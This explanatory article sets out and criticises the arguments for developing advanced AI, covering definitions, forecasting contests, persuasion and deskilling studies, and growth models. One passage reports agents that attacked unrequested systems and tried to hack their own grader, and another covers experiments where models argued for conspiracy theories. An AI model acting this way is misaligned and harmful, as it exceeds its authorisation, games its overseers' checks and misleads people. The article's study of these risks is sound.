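# Arguments for developing advanced AI: aid to human reasoning, automation, and benefits that only advanced systems would bring

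## What the case for advanced AI claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do by thinking, such as writing, planning, recognising faces or proving theorems. Several companies are trying to build "advanced AI", an umbrella term for systems that go well beyond those now in public use in ability, range or how long they can work without a person. People who favour building such systems give three main reasons: they would help people reason, take over cognitive work, including research, and bring benefits, such as cures for ageing, that less capable systems would not bring in time. Each reason depends on a comparison with what today's systems, or deliberately limited ones, could do instead, and advocates often leave that comparison unstated.

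### Kinds of AI

Specialised AI handles a single domain. An early example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, comes up more often in arguments about medicine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classes AlphaFold as superhuman because it does this more accurately than the best scientists can. Its skill does not extend to other medical research tasks, such as planning a clinical trial.

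Current systems (those in public use in December 2026) are far more general. They work as agents, carrying out the many steps of a task by themselves, over hours or days and sometimes in large teams. They write much of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI has proved major theorems that mathematicians had left open. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also described an incident in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

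Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can, but definitions vary. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a level called "Exceptional AGI", which is a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researcher Tom Davidson, whom they quote, defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports a looser usage, in which AGI is AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. These differences matter for the arguments because a system that outperformed nearly every expert but was very expensive to run would meet Shah and colleagues' definition but not Davidson's, and would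 do little for economic growth.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, writes of "powerful AI" and gives it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
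- It carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks by itself and asks for clarification when it needs to, like a good employee.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

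Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his definition unchanged and puts powerful AI perhaps one or two years away. Current systems already have some of the six properties in the definition. By Amodei's account, models already had the speed in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Powerful AI still differs from current systems mainly in its level and breadth of skill.

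Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, though some experts reserve the term for AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), declines to draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence, and Arena Magazine described Amodei's "powerful AI" as what others might call AGI or superintelligence. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the White House issued an executive order in September 2026 to rebrand AI across federal agencies as "Super Intelligence". A US government document with that phrase in its title may therefore be about ordinary chatbots.

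### Four premises

The arguments for advanced AI differ in subject but share a form. In full, it has four premises:

1. A certain benefit is large.
2. Advanced AI would deliver it.
3. Nothing less would deliver it as soon or as cheaply.
4. The benefit outweighs the risk and cost that advanced AI adds.

The argument for using advanced AI to find a new cancer drug has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false. The first is that the benefit would be large. A drug that adds only two weeks of life is a small benefit, even if only advanced AI could find it and at trivial cost. The second is that advanced AI could deliver the benefit. It could not deliver a cure if the tumour evolved resistance to every molecule that anyone designed. The third is that the benefit requires advanced AI. This is false if a specialised protein model in an ordinary laboratory could find the cure in the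 same year for less money. The fourth is that the benefit would outweigh the harm. It would not if the same system helped a terrorist group design a virus that killed more people than the cancer did.

It is easy to mistake evidence for one premise as support for another. For example, the number of cancer deaths shows that a cure would be a large benefit, but not what would find one. The comparison with lesser systems is also unusually unstable because current systems keep improving. A new medical achievement by a current system makes it more plausible that advanced AI would deliver cures, but less plausible that only advanced AI could.

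In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not a set probability but depends on how carefully developers train, inspect, test and hold back their systems. His January essay names the dangers he has in mind: AI systems with hostile aims of their own, their use for mass destruction, their use to seize power, mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth, and upheaval from the speed of change. On his view, whether the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks might therefore depend on how careful its developers are.

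### Three arguments, and a separate claim about rivals

The argument from aid to reasoning is that AI can help people with tasks they still do themselves. Shah and colleagues expect AI assistants to act as "cognitive prosthetics" that help people grasp difficult theories and sort through conflicting information, and they cite research in which people forecast more accurately with a language model's help. In Bostrom's more ambitious version, superintelligence advises on the consequences of world-scale decisions and helps states coordinate to avoid war. Since current systems already help people reason, an advocate has to show how much more people would gain from better ones.

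Automation removes the person from the task. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* compares AI to engines, saying it could do for cognitive work what mechanisation did for physical work, automating much of it and assisting with most of the rest. Shah and colleagues add that many copies of one system could work on important problems at the same time, which would make cognitive labour abundant. That abundance may not deliver the expected benefits, because a single task that still needs a person, or an experiment that takes a year, can hold up all the others.

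The argument from exclusive benefits starts from outcomes that would not arrive without advanced AI, or would not arrive in time or at a bearable cost. The usual example is the reversal of ageing. In this argument, the comparison with less advanced systems is at least explicit. The argument could also hold if the other two failed. Even if current systems gave people all the help with reasoning they could use, and automation did little for ordinary growth, one sufficiently important cure might still require a more advanced system.

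The case from benefits is distinct from the strategic claim that rivals will build advanced AI anyway, though people often make the two arguments together. In one sentence of his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the second of these grounds belongs to the case from benefits. The claim about rivals would still apply if advanced AI were useful only for weapons, and the benefits would still be a reason to build it if there were only one developer. The two arguments can even conflict. If a rival will build advanced AI regardless and share the resulting cures, those cures give no one else a reason to hurry.

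### Who makes the case

Google DeepMind's most detailed statement of the benefits appears in a paper on safety. Shah and colleagues say they work on the dangers of AGI because they believe its benefits outweigh them, provided developers take appropriate precautions. They group the benefits under three aims: raising living standards across the world, deepening human knowledge, and lowering barriers to innovation.

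On living standards, proponents cite an estimate by the economists Jones and Summers that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4 to society, and plausibly more than $20 after accounting for health gains, effects across borders and errors in measuring inflation. They also cite a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which AGI raises everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in a developed country, a tenfold rise in world output worth about $13,500 trillion. On education, they say that before the pandemic an estimated 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text, and that if every child reached basic skills, world output in 2100 would be 56% higher than on present trends.

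These numbers show how large the benefits could be, but they are much weaker evidence that AGI would produce them. Universal basic skills would bring the same gain whether people or AI did the teaching, and Russell's scenario assumes that AGI would deliver the benefits, which a skeptic would question.

Shah and colleagues describe scientific systems that find patterns across the data of many laboratories, digest whole fields of literature, model relationships among hundreds of thousands of variables, and design and run experiments through robots. Lower barriers to innovation would let individuals and small organisations take on problems that now need a large institution. Much of the supporting evidence comes from systems well short of AGI. Students who practised with GPT-4, a general model from 2023, did better on mathematics problems from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A neural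 network for materials science found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, and Shah and colleagues note that this took only existing technology. Such results support the claim that AGI would bring these benefits, but weaken the claim that only AGI could. For forecasting, Shah and colleagues expect "materially higher" benefits from AGI than from today's assistants, but they do not quantify the difference.

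They also place the burden of proof on those who would forgo the benefits, writing that such decisions "require significant evidence and careful consideration". Someone who gave more weight to the dangers would ask the builders for evidence instead.

Amodei sorts the benefits into five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. By September 2026 he was writing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, though he calls such forecasts guesses. He gave a personal reason for urgency, his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. He also acknowledges that AI companies that talk up AI's benefits "can come off like propagandists". His company and Google DeepMind both have a commercial interest in making this argument, which is a reason to examine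 it closely but does not show that any premise is false.

Bostrom makes the boldest claims. He writes that superintelligence would devise cures for all diseases and therapies that restore youthful vigour to the old and the sick, and that it could help protect humanity from war, new bioweapons and other threats. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Other writers compare developing AGI to Russian roulette, but he compares it to the choice facing a heart patient who can either have a dangerous operation or die of the disease. The analogy assumes that no milder treatment would work, which again presupposes that less advanced systems could not bring the same benefits. It also leads Bostrom to a model of when to develop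 superintelligence. Under this model, a high chance of catastrophe is often acceptable, and only the interests of people now alive count.

### Doubters, and a map of positions

Some economists and prominent figures in AI expect less from the technology. The economist William Nordhaus, in work that Shah and colleagues cite, estimated that growth rates of 20% a year were a century or more away. Daron Acemoglu, also an economist, expected AI to add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus and François Chollet doubted that current methods would soon lead to AGI, if they led there at all; Ng thought it "many decades away". Those four spoke in 2025 or earlier, and progress in 2026 has counted against the slower forecasts, though it has not yet tested the economists' doubts as directly.

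Other critics agree that the benefits are large but deny that they require advanced AI. They favour specialised systems, or "tool AI", designed not to combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

A third camp rejects the weighing of benefit against risk. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an international deal. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, regards recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei as arguments for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone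 does their job. People in this camp may still think the benefits are real. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Those who hold the dominance doctrine, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine, such as Yudkowsky, expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or never recover its position. Those who hold the replacement doctrine, of whom LeCun is the clearest example, expect AI to take over many human tasks and speed up growth and science while states, markets and the human species carry on. All four researchers behind the survey give e-mail addresses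 at ControlAI or Conjecture and close with a call for urgent international coordination, so they are themselves party to the dispute.

Nearly all of what they report about benefits falls under the replacement doctrine, where their map fits people's actual views poorly. They define that doctrine partly by the expectation that AI will not produce breakthroughs on its own, yet they include Amodei's 2024 essay, which predicts breakthroughs. They also quote him in support of the dominance doctrine and cite his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe. The map has no place for Bostrom's position. He expects superintelligence to transform human life and accepts that it may kill everyone, but still thinks that people alive today should mostly want it soon.

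## AI as an aid to human reasoning

An aid to reasoning improves the judgement of a person or group, whereas an oracle gives answers that people simply believe. Suppose a doctor asks an AI system about a chest X-ray. If the system only answers "pneumonia" and she accepts it, the patient may get the right treatment, but she is no better at reading X-rays and cannot tell when the system is wrong. If the system points out a faint shadow she had missed and explains why an infection would cause it, she can check the explanation against the image and may spot the next such shadow herself.

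The same system can serve as an oracle or as an aid to reasoning, depending on how it answers and what people do with the answer. Oracles can be valuable too. An accurate flood warning can save lives even if nobody who receives it understands the model behind it. Researchers can judge how good an oracle an AI would be by testing whether it answers correctly, but to learn whether it aids reasoning, they have to measure what people believe or can do after using it.

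### Five kinds of help

People often reason badly because they do not have time to read enough. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of proposals from a research group that studies how AI may change society, suggests that cheap cognitive labour could fix this. People tend to agree when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is that smoking causes cancer, and AI could gather equally strong evidence on much harder questions. The model is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research for others to criticise and spot-check. An organisation that used AI could do the same for far more topics, so people would not have to take its conclusions on trust.

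AI can also check claims as a person encounters them. It can look up the relevant statistic, or suggest a rough estimate where none exists. It can also turn a vague claim into one that evidence could settle. For example, it might turn "Crime is out of control" into a claim about burglaries per thousand homes in 2020 and 2025.

AI could help people find gaps in their own arguments. Forethought suggests giving an AI system a person's stated views and having it search for contradictions or uneven standards of evidence. For example, someone might dismiss a study of sugar taxes because it had only 200 participants, then accept a study of 50 whose findings they prefer. The system could also respond as a thoughtful opponent would, so that the person could test an argument before making it in public. In each case, the person would still judge what to revise.

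Forecasts help people make decisions by estimating the probability of events that matter to those decisions, such as a flu strain spreading by winter. They also provide a way to test the AI. Developers can train a model only on text from before a certain date, ask it about later events, and see which methods gave the best answers. The same experiment cannot be run on people because they cannot forget what they already know about those events.

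AI can also help groups that disagree. In a 2024 trial published in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one likely to win the most support. It then revised that statement in response to members' criticisms. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups ended less divided than they began. This is a gain if the aim is to find a policy people can live with, but it is weaker evidence of better judgement, because groups can also agree on a mistake.

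### Better judgement as a benefit that improves the others

Advocates give this kind of help special weight because nearly every other benefit depends on decisions. A cure does little good if a health ministry refuses to buy it after misreading the trial. Forethought applies the same reasoning to the dangers of AI, arguing that very few people want AI to seize power, so most of the risk of a takeover comes from people who underestimate the danger and make a mistake. Excellent advice that people trusted would therefore make a takeover less likely. AI could also help draft treaties and design ways to monitor compliance.

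In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit organisation, ran the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which paid fellows $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks building prototypes of tools for understanding complex situations and coordinating action. The foundation worries that rapid change will leave leaders disoriented, and thinks the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk", meaning a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

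People may understand a danger and still not act to avoid it. For example, the heads of two AI companies could read and trust the same forecast that a race between them is dangerous, but race anyway because each expects the other to. The foundation therefore wants tools for coordination as well as for understanding. Neither organisation supports its case with a trial, and Forethought says that researchers should ideally test whether the methods help people answer difficult questions.

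The timing of the help matters as much as its quality. Forethought disputes the argument, sometimes made, that humanity can leave its hardest questions until AI can help answer them, because AI may gain the abilities that cause the problems before it becomes good at analysing them. Delay could also make good advice harder to accept. People can agree now that an AI method is reliable, while nobody knows which side of a controversy its results will support. Once the results are known, the losing side has a reason to call the method unreliable.

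This argument supports improving the advice AI gives sooner than its other abilities, and Forethought would do so mainly by getting more out of existing models. Better methods of drawing out what a model can already do also help people supervise it, whereas a more capable model with hostile aims could use its extra ability against people. The most detailed form of the argument from better judgement therefore gives only weak support for building advanced AI soon.

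### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting has some of the clearest measurements of AI judgement. A raw success rate is not much use, since anyone can get a perfect score on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise. Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that researchers have to compare forecasters with one another. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with a record of exceptional accuracy.

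The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for people and AI systems. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, when the result was still open. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, a person was second with 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people. He has since changed his mind, though he also works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasting.

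Forecasting performance depends heavily on the research process around the model. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. A bot that Metaculus built from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a news search service came 33rd in the same contest, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The company Cassi AI uses a longer procedure. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

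Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
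| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time). Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Evidence from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off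 events and so require judgement as well as data. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

On the market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, found that none reliably beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The two may well be equally accurate, but on these questions neither clearly added information beyond the market price.

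### Forecasting with AI at hand

These contests measure how well AI forecasts on its own, not whether it helps people forecast better. A preregistered trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, first released in 2024, tested the latter, with partly encouraging results. About a thousand people answered forecasting questions and could consult a language model. One group's model was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, another's was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the trial did not show why they helped. Even the overconfident assistant may have supplied useful facts, or arguing with it may have made people think harder. The second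 explanation would be a better sign for people's own judgement.

Help for each person can still leave a group worse off. Averaging many forecasts works because different people's errors partly cancel. If each of *n* forecasters has errors with variance *s*², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the variance of the average's error is

*s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

When 100 people's forecasting errors are independent, the correlation between those errors (*r*) is zero, and averaging the forecasts cuts the variance to 1% of a single forecast's. If they all consult the same AI and *r* rises to 0.5, the average has about half the variance of a single forecast, and adding a million people would barely lower it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the danger as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source.

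Using several different models would help. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, models become more accurate by discussing a question when they differ from one another, but not when they are copies of the same model. A weaker forecaster whose errors differ from the team's can improve the team more than a stronger one whose forecasts match the team's. Adding more bots does not help by itself. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten.

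### Dialogue can lead people to truth or falsehood

An AI system that can talk people out of false beliefs may be just as good at persuading people to adopt them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (nine in ten of the theories were false), rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

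The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. Restoring the usual safeguards made almost no difference. People's own scepticism did not reliably protect them, as those who heard the misleading case rated the model's arguments as somewhat stronger and trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against the theory.

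Some results do show an advantage for the truth. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. In a later experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, people misled in the first experiment believed the theory less than when they started.

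In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined how persuasive AI is and why. In their first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children.

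AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information, faster. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The training was also a small test of AI as a teacher. Debaters saw which of their conversations had worked and what AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not measurably improve.

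These findings weaken the hope that better arguments will always favour the truth. Someone who receives 300 words of confident claims every few seconds cannot check them all, so even a change of mind in the right direction may owe more to trust in the system than to reasoning. The safeguards work only if whoever runs the system wants them, and a political campaign with its own model can leave out the instruction to be accurate. Forethought proposes AI that warns people about dishonest tactics, and laws that would make political chatbots cite sources for their claims or take the same position with every voter. It also warns that people could set such AI to block any argument against their existing beliefs, including correct ones.

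More capable systems would probably make this problem worse, since they could persuade people more effectively in either direction. AI may still help people who use an honest system, but greater capability does not guarantee truer beliefs.

### Losing the skill

People who rely on AI may lose, or never acquire, the skill they would need to catch its mistakes. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths and some in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4%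 to 22.4%.

The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may explain part of it. In another 734 colonoscopies, doctors used AI and found at least one adenoma in 25.3%. That is higher than the rate without AI after its introduction, but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced.

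Randomised trials find a similar effect on learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested different kinds of help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse when both groups then took an exam without AI. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers, instead of answers, improved practice scores even more and largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

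One reply is that people need not keep every skill. Few sailors today can find their longitude from the stars, and satellite navigation serves them better. This reply is convincing where the tool is reliable and its failures are easy to notice. But a colonoscopy system gives no warning when it misses a growth, so doctors still need to be able to spot growths themselves. A better reply, supported by the trials with students and programmers, is that the loss of skill depends on how the tool is designed and how people use it. The harm is therefore avoidable, but making the AI more capable won't prevent it, because people have even less reason to practise when a system answers nearly every question correctly.

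### Answers that nobody understands

A correct answer from an AI may do little for human understanding if nobody can follow it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem was a sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A company that rushes to announce a solution can skip that work, and if mathematicians do not take it up, the new ideas may never spread.

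Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of what people learn by attempting a problem themselves. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for any higher power. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours to get 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, and the next row is 6, 6. He found that repeating this process with *n*th powers always leads to a constant row, whose value is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He did not prove the theorem, but he later understood difference sequences much better than if he had first met them in class. He would have missed out on that understanding if an AI had given him a proof.

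Gowers nevertheless did not sign the declaration. He writes that some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others want above all to understand and value solving problems as a means. He thinks both temperaments are legitimate and that the declaration comes close to calling one of them wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, a basic family of algebraic objects, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In his view, mathematicians can build on a computer-checked proof in the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, replies on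 the same site that universities themselves reward papers over understanding. He also questions why AI should become superb at proving theorems but stay poor at everything else.

Nguyen is right that a result can help people reason before they understand its proof. Mathematicians can use a theorem that AI has proved to settle other questions, including ones they understand well. But the theorem gives them only a new premise to reason from, and does not teach them how to approach the next problem or which problems deserve attention. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Cowen (2026) expects the same trade-off in his own subject. Fewer economists may internalise its ways of thinking once AI supplies the right answer on demand. He finds this disturbing but still expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits.

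The medallists' objection is therefore strongest where understanding is the goal, as in research training, or where people must choose their own aims. It is much weaker against using AI to find a drug, because patients benefit whether or not anyone can explain why the drug works.

### What current systems supply, and what better ones could add

Current systems already give much of this help. They forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters, at far lower cost. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. He estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the trial of the AI mediator dates from the same year.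 For these uses, wider access, honest instructions and tools that make people think would probably help more than extra capability.

More capable systems could help most with long investigations, where one missed source can spoil the result, and with explanation. A system that could turn an enormous machine-made proof into ideas a graduate student could follow would address much of the medallists' complaint. It would need to identify what a particular reader finds difficult and which details to leave out.

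They might also answer harder kinds of forecasting question. Alexander's first example is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers need this kind most, because they want to compare the results of different choices. It is also hard to check, because only one party wins and nobody sees what the market would have done under the other. Ethics and much of philosophy have no agreed answers to score against. Forethought suggests finding methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and applying them to questions without. A more capable system might well give better advice on such questions, but people would have a harder time telling whether it had.

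## Automating cognitive work and the growth it could bring

When a lawyer drafts contracts with AI, output still depends on how many hours the lawyer can work. If AI drafts them alone, the firm can produce more by renting more computers. Companies can add computers much faster than a country can train lawyers, so automation could in principle raise growth far more than better advice could. Forecasts of annual growth in 2040 range from slightly above the usual 2% to more than 30%, mostly because forecasters disagree about the tasks that machines cannot yet do.

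### Why every task can become a bottleneck

A restaurant has to buy food, cook it, serve it and keep accounts. Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the whole economy in this way, as a set of tasks that all contribute to output. A firm can do each task with labour or with capital, which includes machines and software, and it picks whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from labour to capital. For a finite list of tasks, their production function is

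*Y* = *Z* × [*α*₁/*Y*₁^*r* + *α*₂/*Y*₂^*r* + … ]^(−1/*r*), where *r* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*.

*Y* is total output, *Y*₁ is the amount of the first task done, *α*₁ is that task's weight, and *Z* is general productivity. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes *r* positive.

The effect is easiest to see when *σ* is ½, so that *r* is 1. With two equally weighted tasks and *Z* = 1, output is 1/(½/*Y*₁ + ½/*Y*₂). If the economy does one unit of each task, output is 1. If it does ten units of the first task and still one of the second, output rises only to 1.82, and even an infinite amount of the first task raises it only to 2. Similarly, a driver who covers the first half of a road instantly only doubles her average speed, because the second half takes as long as before.

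Any task can hold back the rest in this way. However fast the restaurant cooks, it can feed only as many people as it can serve. Economists call such limiting tasks weak links. If *σ* were one or more, there would be no weak links, and infinite productivity in a single task would make output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti choose a value of 0.3 for substitution between tasks. Most of the estimates they cite for substitution between capital and labour as a whole lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. They also cite the history of computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the dot-com boom to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other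 inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell.

Other modellers choose higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, and itself adopts 0.61. The difference changes the results a great deal.

### Infinitely good software

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI did everything that software now does with infinite productivity. If a set of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP, making those tasks infinitely productive multiplies GDP by

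[1/(1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With *σ* at ½ the exponent is 1, so GDP rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. They then apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what the economy pays to labour, or a third of GDP. The gains for several elasticities are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
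|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3.2% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

Someone who finds 19% absurdly low for infinite intelligence may believe in a higher elasticity. The formula also holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out two important effects. People who used to do cognitive work could move to other jobs, and the infinite supply of thought could produce inventions that make physical work more productive. The second omission matters most to advocates of advanced AI, who expect most of the benefit to come from inventions.

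### How growth could explode

Jones and Tonetti add inventions to their model in the second half of their paper. Society spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. The machines then take over more tasks, including tasks in research itself. The outcome of this loop depends on whether people always have to do some of the tasks. Benjamin Jones, a different economist, models research separately and finds bottlenecks there too.

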